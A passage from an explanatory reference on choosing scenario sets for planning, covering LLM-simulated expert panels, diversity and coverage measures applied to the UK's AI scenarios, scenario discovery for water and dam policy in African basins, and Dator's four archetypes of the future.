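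Ross and Ross then simulated 10,000 paths in five-year steps, varying the scores at random. Scores varied more when experts were less confident in them, with a standard deviation ranging from 0.2 at the highest confidence to 1.5 at the lowest. In the worked example, weak safety leads strong safety by 2 points in combination 5. Random variation would almost never reverse this lead if the four scores behind it all had the highest confidence, but would reverse it about a quarter of the time if they all had the lowest. A planner who only saw that combination 5 was "consistent" would not know which case applied.

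A second simulated panel, with ten stakeholders, chose one path for closer study. In it, policy becomes stricter in 2045, and public support for the transition falls soon afterwards. The simulation drew these two changes independently at random, though a reader would naturally assume that the stricter policy caused the fall. Ross and Ross warn that consistency does not guarantee a coherent story and that causal language in the storyline is only an interpretation. They suggest that a person check the story before using it to inform decisions.

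Their method leaves far more documentation than a normal workshop. The transcripts contain over 250,000 words and include the reasons for every score, so critics can look up a judgement and challenge it. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take almost 17 hours, about as long as scoring the matrix by hand at the speed assumed above. Most people would check only the scores that decide the result.

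The five experts are also less independent than they look, because one model plays them all. The same mistake about hydrogen can affect the technology expert, the policy expert and their objections to each other. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, but this would help only if the models made different mistakes.

There is little evidence on how closely such panels match human ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares simulated panels with real ones on numerical risk estimates, but finds few suitable studies. Testing whether a model can do more than remember the answer requires individual human estimates published after its training data ends. Only two cybersecurity studies also had the written reasons the comparison needed. In one of them, about ransomware, a panel simulated with GPT-5.1 and another with Opus 4.1 both put the ransom below the baseline for attacks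 without language models. If that was a mistake, combining the two panels would not have corrected it.

Cross-impact scores are harder to check than ransoms because no one can measure whether rivalry promotes fast progress by 2 points or 3. A useful experiment would have human experts and several models separately fill in the matrix for the same factors, then compare which scenarios remain. Disagreement over a score would matter only if it changed that result. Where a single score decided whether a scenario stayed in the set, as in the worked example, people could spend their time on that score and leave most of the other 1,889 to the models.

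## Measuring the diversity of a scenario set: from food security to AI

A consistency test can leave hundreds of combinations when a planner can use only five. The five most consistent are often nearly identical, because a small change to a very consistent scenario tends to produce another very consistent one. Researchers have therefore developed measures of how much the scenarios in a set differ from each other, and of how much of the scenario space is close to at least one of them.

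### Distance, diversity and coverage

The simplest distance between two scenarios is the number of factors on which they have different states. In the first section's table, combinations 5 and 6 differ only in international relations, so their distance is 1. Combinations 1 and 8 differ on all three factors, so theirs is 3. If the factors have scores, the planner can add up the differences instead:

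d(x, y) = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> |x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>|

Here x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> are the scores of scenarios x and y on factor i, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that factor. Every factor has a weight of 1 in the calculations below unless otherwise stated.

Three numbers then describe a set S:

- **Smallest distance:** the lowest d(x, y) for any pair in S. If it is close to zero, two of the scenarios are near-copies.
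- **Mean distance:** the average of d(x, y) over all pairs in S.
- **Covering radius:** max<sub>a∈A</sub> min<sub>s∈S</sub> d(a, s), where A contains every admissible combination, meaning every one that the planner has not screened out. The planner finds the nearest scenario in the set for each admissible combination, and the radius is the largest of these distances.

The smallest and mean distances measure diversity, so higher is better. The covering radius measures coverage, and lower is better, because a large radius means that some admissible future is far from every scenario in the set.

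These goals can conflict even with a single factor. The table shows some possible sets when AI progress is scored from 1 (slow) to 5 (fast) and every score is admissible.

| Scores of the scenarios | Smallest distance | Mean distance | Covering radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |
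| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A planner who can write only two scenarios and wants the most diverse pair will choose 1 and 5, which leaves the middle of the scale two points from the nearest scenario. To get the smallest radius, the planner might instead choose 2 and 4, which are less extreme but leave every score within one point of a scenario.

A policy that works at both extremes may not work in between, because the middle can have problems of its own. A retraining scheme for office workers might be unnecessary if AI stalls and useless if AI soon does the jobs they retrain for as well. It would matter most if AI advanced at a moderate speed, and a minister with only the two extreme scenarios might never think of it.

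### Searching for the most diverse set

*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) calls the two faults from the first section conservatism, where every scenario stays close to business as usual, and imbalance, where the set is an arbitrary mixture of conservative and extreme scenarios. To avoid them, the paper proposes Scenario Diversity Analysis, which takes a list of factors and states and searches for the set of scenarios that differ most from one another.

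The method needs one number to maximise. As Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, explain, it combines the two distances:

D = (1 − w) × smallest distance + w × mean distance

The table shows why D uses both the mean distance and the smallest distance. The sets 1, 2, 5 and 1, 3, 5 have the same mean distance, although the first has two slow futures and one very fast one. Only the smallest distance shows this imbalance. The set 1, 1, 5, 5 even has a higher mean than 1, 2, 4, 5, despite its duplicates. With w at 0.5, the more varied set still gets the higher D, 1.67 against 1.33. But the planner has to choose w, and if it is above 0.75, the set with duplicates scores higher, which defeats the purpose of measuring diversity.

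Carlsen and colleagues applied their method to the storylines behind the climate panel's emissions scenarios and found that the set was not maximally diverse. That alone is a mild criticism, because it is true of every set except the highest-scoring one. It is more serious when combined with Schweizer and Kriegler's finding, reached by a different method, that the same set underrepresented carbon-intensive futures.

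The calculation produces only combinations of states, so somebody still has to write the stories. Carlsen and colleagues see this as an advantage. Planners can give each combination its own logic, as they would in a good workshop, while the calculation keeps the stories different from one another.

Two scenarios can also start from different assumptions and lead to the same result, so Eker and Kwakkel measured distances between outcomes. Their example was a computer model of a city deciding how much pollution to release into a lake each year. They rescaled the outcomes to make them comparable and calculated the straight-line distance between them. This is a better guide for a decision-maker who cares about the state of the lake, but it requires a model that turns assumptions into outcomes, which most written scenarios lack. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability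 and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) also considers whether a policy fails in the scenario, a criterion the next section covers.

### Food security and disagreement about what counts as different

*Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) describes a way to search the plausible combinations left by a morphological analysis for a small, maximally diverse set. People who write scenarios together may disagree about which differences are large, so the set is meant to hold up even if they are unsure how to define the factors and states, or which combinations they would call diverse. CGIAR, an international partnership for agricultural research, and its partners used the resulting software for regional scenarios about environmental change, food security and livelihoods.

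For example, a farmer might give 3 points to the difference between a dry and a wet decade and 1 point to whether borders are open or closed to food imports, while a trade official does the reverse. Two scenarios that differ only in rainfall are then 3 points apart for the farmer and 1 for the official. Two that differ in both respects are 4 points apart for both people, so they can both accept that pair without agreeing on which difference matters more.

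### Covering every state

Scenarios can be far apart and still leave out some states. In *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) criticise methods that maximise distance, including Lord and colleagues' method, because such methods may omit states that participants had judged relevant and plausible. The set 1, 1, 5, 5 is an extreme case because it includes no state between slow and fast.

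Seeve and Vilkkumaa filter by consistency first. Experts rate how well each pair of states fits together, from −3 to 3, and the consistency of a combination is the average over all its pairs:

c̄(s) = 2 / (J(J − 1)) × Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>j</sub>)

J is the number of factors, and c<sub>ij</sub> is the rating for the states of factors i and j. Unlike a strict pairwise check, this average lets several good matches make up for one bad one, so a single doubtful pair need not eliminate an interesting future. The experts can rate pairs they think are impossible at minus infinity.

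The planner keeps the most consistent combinations, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000. A computer then finds the smallest group of them that includes every state still available. If several groups are equally small, it chooses the one whose least consistent scenario is as consistent as possible. A factor with four states requires at least four scenarios, so the factor with the most states determines the minimum size of the group.

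Seeve and Vilkkumaa illustrate this with an invented Finnish electricity company. The full grid has six factors and 1,728 combinations, but three factors are enough to show the method: competition (four states), customer turnover (three) and digitalisation (three), which give 36 combinations. In the table, 1-2-1 means the first state of competition, the second of turnover and the first of digitalisation.

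| Set | Consistency of each scenario | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3-2, 3-3-3, 2-1-1, 1-2-1 | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 3-3-2, 2-2-1, 4-3-3, 1-1-1 | 2, 2, 2.67, 3 | 2.42 | 2 |

Both sets contain all ten states. The method chooses the first, although it has a lower average than the second and leaves out 1-1-1, the most consistent combination. This choice is reasonable if readers will judge the set by its weakest story.

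The winning set is also less varied than its coverage of every listed state suggests. Customer turnover is high in both 4-3-2 and 3-3-3, while 2-1-1 and 1-2-1 both have little digitalisation and low or moderate turnover. A manager might reasonably complain that the four scenarios tell only two stories. The search had little else to choose from, because all six candidates that passed the consistency filter were variations on those two.

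Covering every state is also much easier than covering every important combination. Combinations 1 and 8 in the first section together contain all six states but miss the AI race.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa used their method to develop scenarios for the Finnish National Emergency Supply Organization. They also wrote software that plots the candidate scenarios on a two-dimensional map, so that people without mathematical training can see which ones are close together. This makes it easier to notice when four scenarios cover only two themes.

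It is harder to establish whether this calculation beats simpler methods. In *Scenario search*, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) compared their optimisation method with three others: crossing a few main factors, starting from recurring types of future, and grouping similar results. They used a simple model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Their method could generate more diverse, plausible and comprehensive sets than the others, but they had designed it to do well on those criteria, so this result was to be expected. They did not test whether the sets helped anyone make better decisions.

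### Six global sets

*Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Stockholm Environment Institute, measured the diversity of six major global sets and found that they performed relatively well. Many researchers rely on such sets, so the result may not carry over to one that a single ministry writes in a few weeks.

The study also points to a trade-off between covering more of the scenario space and adding redundancy, which the measures above can quantify. Adding a scenario to a set can never increase the covering radius or the smallest distance between scenarios. On the scale from 1 to 5, going from scenarios at 1, 3 and 5 to one at every score cuts the radius from 1 to 0, but it also cuts the smallest distance from 2 to 1. The new scenarios at 2 and 4 fill gaps, but each is only one point away from two existing scenarios.

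Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues raise the same concern about classic ways of structuring a set. The most common way, according to Seeve and Vilkkumaa, is to take the two most important and uncertain factors, cross their extremes to get four scenarios, and fill in everything else by intuition. Each scenario then shares one of its two main states with each of two others. If the planner lets the remaining factors follow the main two, the four scenarios will overlap considerably, even if their titles are very different.

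### The UK scenarios, measured

The Government Office for Science picked its original five AI scenarios partly for their diversity and revised them in June 2026. It did not publish a measure of how far apart they are, but anyone can calculate one from the scores in its narratives.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
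| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Every pair of scenarios differs on five or six factors, so counting those factors doesn't help here. Adding up the score differences is more informative. For *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, the sum is 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 8, out of a possible 24. The last column of the next table merges three of the factors, for reasons explained below.

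| Pair | Distance, six factors | Distance, three factors merged |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation Economy – Take-Off | **8** | **4.67** |
| Slow Burn – Open Frontier | 9 | 6.33 |
| Slow Burn – Augmented Growth | 9 | 5.00 |
| Augmented Growth – Transformation Economy | 10 | 8.00 |
| Open Frontier – Augmented Growth | 12 | 8.67 |
| Open Frontier – Transformation Economy | 12 | 8.67 |
| Open Frontier – Take-Off | 12 | 7.33 |
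| Slow Burn – Transformation Economy | 13 | 7.00 |
| Augmented Growth – Take-Off | 14 | **10.67** |
| Slow Burn – Take-Off | **17** | 9.67 |
| Mean | 11.6 | 7.6 |

Measured on six factors, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* are the closest pair, and *Slow Burn* and *Take-Off* are the farthest apart. Annex C gives *Slow Burn* an access score of 2. Using that score would change four of the distances by one point each, but the closest and farthest pairs would stay the same.

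The UK set is quite diverse by this measure. Its mean distance is about 80 per cent of 14.4, the maximum possible for five scenarios. A set reaches that maximum when, on every factor, two scenarios are at one end of the scale and three are at the other.

A higher diversity score would not necessarily mean a better set. Using only scores of 1 and 5, a planner can find five combinations that are all at least 12 points apart, compared with 8 for the closest UK pair. One such set includes a future with the lowest capability, the lowest adoption and the highest labour displacement. This is implausible, because weak AI that few people rely on is unlikely to put huge numbers out of work. A search for diversity strongly favours futures like this unless someone has already removed them.

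### Factors that move together

Capability, adoption and labour displacement account for 11 of the 17 points between *Slow Burn* and *Take-Off*. The Government Office for Science expects more capable AI to be more widely used and to displace more workers, and considers higher adoption necessary for significant displacement. If faster progress raises all three, the sum counts the same difference three times.

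A simple correction is to replace the three scores with their average, which leaves four factors and a maximum distance of 16. The averages are 1 for *Slow Burn*, 2.33 for *Open Frontier*, 3 for *Augmented Growth*, 4 for *Transformation Economy* and 4.67 for *Take-Off*. The closest pair stays the same, but the farthest is now *Augmented Growth* and *Take-Off*, which differ most in security and cooperation. *Slow Burn* and *Augmented Growth* become almost as close as the closest pair, even though the first is a disappointment and the second a boom, because both have fairly safe AI, moderate access and limited job losses.

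The planner has no obvious place to stop merging. Across the five scenarios, security and cooperation correlate at 0.69, slightly higher than the 0.67 between capability and adoption. If the planner merges security and cooperation as well, *Slow Burn* and *Take-Off* are again the farthest pair. *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* are the closest pair in all three versions, so that result is much more reliable than any claim about the farthest pair.

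Merging also loses information. A future that scores 5 for capability but only 1 each for adoption and displacement averages 2.33, the same as *Open Frontier*, where AI is weak and moderately used. The merged factor therefore can't distinguish *Open Frontier* from a future with powerful AI that hardly anyone uses, which is the gap found earlier in this set. The factors are correlated within the set partly because the office assumed they would be, and anyone who corrects for the correlation accepts that assumption.

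*Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* (Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki, 2025) builds correlations into the selection itself. It treats each factor as a continuous quantity that follows a bell curve around its expected value. The correlation between each pair of factors comes from experts or data. Six factors require 15 correlations, compared with 375 judgements for a full pairwise check of the UK grid. The planner then picks scenarios along the principal components, the independent directions in which the factors vary together. For the UK factors, one such direction might run from weak, little-used AI with few job losses to capable, widely used AI with many.

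This avoids dividing each factor into states, a step Aalto and colleagues consider fairly arbitrary. It also produces assumptions that people can test later against forecasts and events. But it assumes that factors are linearly related, and labour displacement could easily stay low until AI is reliable enough to work alone, then jump. A planner who uses only the first one or two components will also tend to get futures in which the factors move together as expected. A future with strong AI but low adoption goes against the expected correlation, so it would probably appear late or not at all.

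### The future farthest from the set

Over all 15,625 combinations in the 2026 grid, the UK set has a covering radius of 12. One combination at that distance has the maximum score for capability, access, labour displacement and cooperation, a security score of 3 and an adoption score of 1. This is another future in which AI displaces a great many workers even though it is little used, so it is a poor reason to criticise the set.

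The radius should therefore be calculated only after screening. Suppose the planner admits only combinations in which labour displacement is at most one point above adoption, a rule that all five published scenarios satisfy. The radius falls to 11. One of the combinations at this distance is much more interesting:

| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
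|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant combination | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In this scenario, anyone can access AI that outperforms experts, but it is so unsafe that most organisations restrict it to minor tasks, and governments have agreed on common standards to contain the danger. This combination is unusual, but each part can be explained. The Government Office for Science would normally expect such capable and accessible AI to be widely used, but it also expects people to distrust insecure systems and acknowledges that poor security could bring countries together.

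The published scenario nearest to the missing future is *Slow Burn*, 11 points away, because it also has low adoption and few job losses. An official who planned with it instead would prepare for weak AI with good security. *Take-Off* matches the missing future on capability and security but is 14 points away, since its AI runs much of the economy and its governments are in an arms race. Adding the missing future as a sixth scenario would raise the mean distance from 11.6 to 12.3 and leave the smallest distance at 8, so it would add no redundancy by this measure.

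Screening can also hide gaps. If the planner had ruled out high capability with low adoption, the calculation would have excluded that combination, and the covering radius might have improved without any change to the scenarios. Anyone who reports the radius should also publish the rules for which combinations are admissible.

### Scales, weights and missing factors

In the sums, a step on one scale counts as much as a step on any other. But the office set the ends of each scale at the most extreme outcomes it considered plausible for 2030. Even an adoption score of 1, for example, means widespread use, because so many people already use AI. A factor with a narrow range of plausible outcomes therefore contributes as much to the distance as one with a wide range.

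Different users also need different weights. *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* are similar for an employment ministry, because both involve mass job losses, but very different for a ministry concerned with keeping AI under control, because their security scores are 4 and 1. If a defence ministry counts only security and cooperation, the closest pairs are *Slow Burn* with *Transformation Economy* and *Open Frontier* with *Take-Off*, each 2 points apart. An analyst can repeat the calculation with each user's weights and look for pairs that are close under every set of weights.

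The 2026 revision shows that scores can fail to reflect a similarity that readers notice. The office merged two scenarios into *Take-Off* although they were 11 points apart on the five factors of 2023, the second-largest distance in the set. *AI "Wild West"* and *Unpredictable Advanced AI* were only 5 points apart, as were *AI Disrupts the Workforce* and *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*. A planner who relied on the distances would have merged one of those pairs instead. The office merged the other two because they shared the theme of AI acting against its operators' intentions, which was only part of the safety factor.

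A factor that nobody listed does not affect any of these numbers. The office mentions several matters that its factors do not cover directly, including loneliness, inequality and engagement in education. Five scenarios with identical assumptions about these matters could get the same diversity score as five that explored them thoroughly.

The office deliberately built one such assumption into all five UK scenarios, that the British government does nothing new about AI. If it added government action as a seventh factor, scored from 1 for none to 5 for a great deal, all five scenarios would score 1. The distances between them would not change, but the covering radius over the whole grid would rise from 12 to 16, because every scenario would be four points further from any future in which the government does a great deal.

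## Choosing scenarios by where a policy fails: three African river basins

The covering radius counts every empty part of the scenario space as a gap, but many of these gaps don't matter for a given decision. For example, the planners of a dam need a scenario with a drought that would leave the turbines idle, but they don't need separate scenarios for fast and slow local population growth if the dam works equally well in both.

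Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, therefore proposes that planners start with the policy, look for the futures in which it would miss its goals, and build their scenarios from those. Lempert argues that this also makes a set of scenarios harder to dismiss. When a set is meant to summarise everything that could happen, people who dislike its implications can call the selection arbitrary. The question of where a policy would fail is narrower, and both supporters and opponents of the policy have reason to want it answered.

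Lempert's most public example is a 2007 analysis he co-wrote of a bill to renew the US government's terrorism insurance programme. It identified the conditions under which the bill would fail to save taxpayers money. A supporter quoted the results in the Senate, and a hostile editorial called the analysis "insidious" but did not dispute the choice of scenarios. This is only one case, reported by someone involved in it.

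Starting with the policy also helps planners decide which surprises deserve attention. Analysts advising the Israeli government on natural gas considered what would happen if Egypt cut off supplies to Israel. The cut-off did not change the ranking of the four strategies, so ministers did not need to settle how likely it was before choosing one.

### Scenario discovery

Bryant and Lempert (2010), in *Thinking inside the box*, present a computer-assisted version of this approach called scenario discovery. It has four steps:

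1. The people involved in the decision agree on the policy, its goals and the uncertain factors.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, giving the factors different values each time.
3. They mark every run in which the policy misses its goals.
4. An algorithm searches for a simple condition that picks out most of the failures and few of the successes, such as "rainfall drops by at least 10 per cent and demand for water doubles".

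The condition is itself the scenario, and it describes a region of the scenario space, whereas most scenarios in earlier sections describe a single point. Planners can then change the policy to cope with that region and rerun the model to see where the new version fails.

The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with all the runs and removes those at one end of a factor's range, for example the wettest futures, so that failures make up a larger share of the runs that remain. It then repeats this step, each time using the factor that raises that share most. The remaining runs lie in a box defined by limits on a few factors.

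Two ratios measure how well a condition works:

- **Coverage** = failures captured / all failures
- **Density** = failures captured / all runs captured

Coverage has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this reference, because it counts only futures in which the policy fails.

For example, a policy might fail in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a condition might hold in 180 runs, 150 of which are failures. The condition's coverage is then 150/200, or 75 per cent, and its density is 150/180, or 83 per cent. The policy fails in 50 of the 820 runs outside the condition, or 6 per cent. The condition is therefore a good warning sign, although it misses a quarter of the failures. The 50 missed failures may have a different cause, so analysts can search the remaining runs for a second condition.

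These percentages depend on how many dry and wet futures the analysts choose to run, so they are not probabilities of failure in the real world. Adding more dry futures could raise the share of failures.

### Catching more failures or fewer false alarms

Loosening a condition usually captures more failures, but also more runs without failures. The table continues the example with a looser and a stricter condition.

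| Condition | Runs captured | Failures captured | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all runs) | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Looser | 300 | 180 | 90% | 60% |
| Original | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Stricter | 100 | 95 | 48% | 95% |

The best choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. An agency that would evacuate a valley whenever the condition held would want high density, because false alarms are expensive. An engineer looking for weaknesses in a dam would want high coverage, because checking a harmless future takes little effort and missing a dangerous one could lead to deaths.

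Lempert reports the same trade-off in a study of American energy research. Analysts ran a model with 384 combinations of assumptions about low-carbon technologies and marked the runs in which stabilising greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million became too expensive for the US economy. The percentages below are Lempert's, and the approximate numbers of runs can be calculated from them because the analysts tested two levels of progress for each of these three technologies.

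| Technologies that make too little progress | Runs captured | High-cost runs captured | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 192 | 77 | 100% | 40% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 96 | 62 | 81% | 65% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 48 | 45 | 58% | 94% |

Every high-cost run had poor progress in carbon capture, but most runs with poor carbon capture were affordable. Requiring poor progress in the other two technologies as well predicts high costs much better, but leaves out 32 of the 77 high-cost runs. Lempert presents the middle version, which adds only one of those two technologies, as the scenario. A government that prepared only for the version with all three would overlook futures in which costs are high even though buildings become more efficient.

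The number of factors matters too, because people have to understand and remember the condition. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains that a rival algorithm, CART, often achieves better coverage and density than PRIM, but often needs so many separate regions that the results become hard to interpret. Studies have therefore generally found PRIM more useful for policy. A minister can plan for a single condition such as "carbon capture and transport both disappoint", but probably not for 15 separate regions.

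Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues tested scenario discovery with two behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers, and found that users preferred more accurate scenarios (*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, 2015). Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona compare the newer machine-learning methods and recommend judging a result's interpretability according to what the result will be used for, such as choosing between policies (*Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis*, 2025).

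### A water plan that ignored the climate

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75 per cent and of recycled water by 600 per cent by 2025. The plan did not account for climate change. RAND later helped the agency test the plan in 200 simulated futures up to 2030, with shortages counting as failure.

The plan did poorly when three of the six uncertain factors combined: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the share of rain that the agency could capture as groundwater fell, and the recycling programme missed its target. The analysts called this scenario *Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling*. Otherwise, the plan should do reasonably well.

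The agency could protect itself by investing in efficiency, but would waste money if the scenario never happened. The analysts calculated that the investment was worthwhile if the scenario was more than 25 per cent likely. Their best estimate, from climate models and interviews with staff and others involved, was 30 per cent. This was too close to the threshold to settle whether to invest, so they worked with the agency on plans that would make some investments only if later observations showed they were needed.

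Experts can sensibly give this scenario a probability because, unlike a detailed story, it includes every future with those three features, whatever else happens. Scenario discovery also postpones the argument about probability until people know which factors matter, so nobody at the agency had to agree on the odds for the other three factors.

### Dams on the Volta, Orange and Zambezi

Choosing scenarios only by where a policy fails can produce a repetitive set. If drought is the greatest threat to a dam, its five worst futures may all be droughts. Eker and Kwakkel add that different policies can fail in different futures, so scenarios chosen to expose one plan's weaknesses may be a poor test of other plans.

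African governments face this problem because they are planning dams and irrigation canals that will last for decades, and nobody knows whether their rivers will carry more water or less. Cervigni, Liden and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Climate Resilience of Africa's Infrastructure*, a World Bank study, estimate how much climate change could alter hydropower revenue in the main river basins. The figures for three of them are in billions of dollars:

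| Basin | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | −0.9 | +3.8 |
| Orange | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Zambezi | −42.1 | +0.9 |

Cervigni and colleagues measure failure by regret, the difference between what a plan earns in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have earned. If a small dam earns $6 billion in a wet future where a large one would have earned $10 billion, the small dam's regret is $4 billion. A wet future can therefore count as a failure even though the dam earns more than expected. If failure meant lost revenue instead, most of the set would be dry futures, especially on the Zambezi. The plan with the least regret there enlarged some hydropower projects and shrank others.

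Finding such failures requires a model of each basin. *Enhancing the climate resilience of Africa's water and energy infrastructure* (Huber-Lee, 2019) describes models that the Stockholm Environment Institute built for seven basins, including these three. Models like these can produce more futures than anyone can study closely. For instance, the IPCC shows forecasts of hydropower and irrigation revenue in African basins under 121 climate scenarios.

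Carlsen and colleagues tested a way of choosing a few scenarios from a large number of simulated ones, using climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi basins as their case. Their method searches for a diverse set of scenarios that are relevant to policy, meaning that their outcomes are extreme enough to make possible policies vulnerable. They introduced the criteria one at a time to see how each affected the choice, and concluded that combining them can make selection systematic and transparent.

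An invented example shows what diversity can change. A ministry has six simulated futures and wants to choose three as scenarios for testing a dam. Each future has a score for river flow and another for electricity demand, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The dam fails in any future where its regret is $4 billion or more.

| Future | River flow | Demand | Regret ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
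| A | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The three futures with the largest regrets are A, B and C, which all have too little water. If the ministry instead removes F, the only future in which the dam succeeds, and picks the most diverse three from the rest, it gets B, D and E. The closest pair in this set differs by a total of 5 points across all scores, compared with 1 point for A and C in the first set. The ministry will now also consider a river with more water than the dam can use (D) and a dam whose electricity few people want to buy (E).

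But the new set leaves out A, the worst future. Once a future passes the failure test, how badly the dam fails in it doesn't affect whether it is chosen. A ministry that worries most about disaster should include A first and then choose the other two for diversity, which gives A, D and E.

Eker and Kwakkel followed the same two steps in their study of a polluted lake. They kept only the runs in which every outcome was in the worse half of its range, then chose the most diverse set from those. With four unrelated outcomes, only one run in 16 would pass this filter. The filter would also remove a future in which the lake dies while the city's economy booms, because only some of the outcomes are bad. Eker and Kwakkel say they don't propose this definition for general use.

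The results suggest that the choice of scenarios can improve the policies. The strategies developed under the selected futures included more robust ones and offered a wider range of trade-offs than those developed under a single reference future. Some of this improvement may come simply from using several futures instead of one.

### When nobody agrees what failure is

Scenario discovery needs a definition of failure. An algorithm cannot choose that definition for a government, and changing it can change the decision. For one African project, Cervigni and colleagues tried three definitions of a robust design. The smallest design minimised the largest regret, and the largest design performed best across the middle range of river flows. Leaving out the driest climates favoured designs in between.

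Some organisations can't start from a policy when choosing scenarios. Lempert notes that the IPCC's emissions scenarios had to avoid discussing policies, so there was no plan to test. Scenario sets for many users pose a similar problem, because the same outcome may be a failure for an oil exporter and a success for a country that imports oil.

Finding where a policy fails doesn't guarantee a remedy either. For Pwalugu, a planned dam in Ghana, Cervigni and colleagues found no design that reduced the regret. Lempert doesn't claim the approach suits every scenario exercise, and says many of its supposed benefits still need rigorous testing.

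### What a model of AI policy would need

For AI policy, an analyst would first need a model that links the policy to its goal. This is feasible for a retraining fund. Say the fund has 100,000 places a year, all of them filled, and succeeds if at least half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones through it. The share who do is:

100,000 × success rate of the courses / number of displaced workers

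If AI displaces 150,000 workers a year and 80 per cent of trainees find jobs, the share is 53 per cent and the fund meets its goal. If only 60 per cent find jobs, the share is 40 per cent and the fund fails. When AI displaces more than 200,000 workers a year, the fund fails even if every trainee finds a job.

A useful model would also have to estimate how AI capability and adoption affect job losses, how long courses take, and whether AI takes over the new jobs before trainees reach them. The analyst could then vary these assumptions over thousands of runs. The results might show that the fund usually fails when firms adopt AI faster than the fund can add training places. That would be a reason to make the number of places rise automatically with unemployment.

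An international agreement to limit AI development would be much harder to model. The analyst would need to represent how capability depends on computing power, how often inspectors detect secret projects, and what governments do when they suspect cheating. There is little evidence about the last of these, so the algorithm's results might only reflect the analyst's guesses. Guivarch and colleagues warn that a model's structure introduces limitations and biases, and running the model more times does not remove them.

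Officials without a model could try their policy in each of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030, but five are far too few for scenario discovery. If the retraining fund fails whenever labour displacement scores 4 or 5, it fails in *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, which are also the only two scenarios that score 1 for global cooperation. The condition "cooperation is 1" therefore has a coverage and density of 100 per cent, although cooperation plays no part in the fund's failure. An official who relied on this result might call for a treaty instead of the extra places the fund needed.

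## Using recurring types of future to find what is missing: five European scenarios for AI

Distance measures and failure tests can't reveal a factor that nobody listed. Planners can look beyond their own list by comparing their set with archetypes, the types of future that recur in other people's scenarios. If most sets include a collapse and theirs doesn't, they should at least have a reason for leaving it out.

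### Dator's four piles

In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Dator (2009), a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, recalls that he began his career expecting good data to reveal the one true future. Instead, he kept finding forecasts that contradicted one another, although each made sense if he accepted its premises. So he collected as many images of the future as he could, from corporate plans, politicians' speeches, opinion polls, science fiction and the last chapters of books. Almost all of them fitted into four groups. The examples below come from scenarios he wrote for students at the International Space University.

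| Type | What defines it | Dator's example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | The economy keeps growing, and governments and schools exist to keep it growing | Global corporations rule a world with more billionaires than ever and a huge underclass |
| Collapse | Society falls to a lower level of development or dies out, from any cause | In a long depression, the rich live in walled cities and travel between them by air |
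| Discipline | People stop putting growth first, because it can't last or destroys things they value more, and organise life around other values | Small self-sufficient communities trade only to stay on good terms with their neighbours |
| Transformation | Technology turns all life, including human life, into something new | Artificial beings do almost all the work, and the old political and economic systems are gone |

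Dator wants every set to contain at least one future of each type. A set can have more than one of the same type, and his space set has two versions of continued growth. He refuses to call any type the best or worst case, because some people would welcome an end to exhausting economic competition, and doctors, lawyers and firefighters already earn their living by dealing with other people's disasters.

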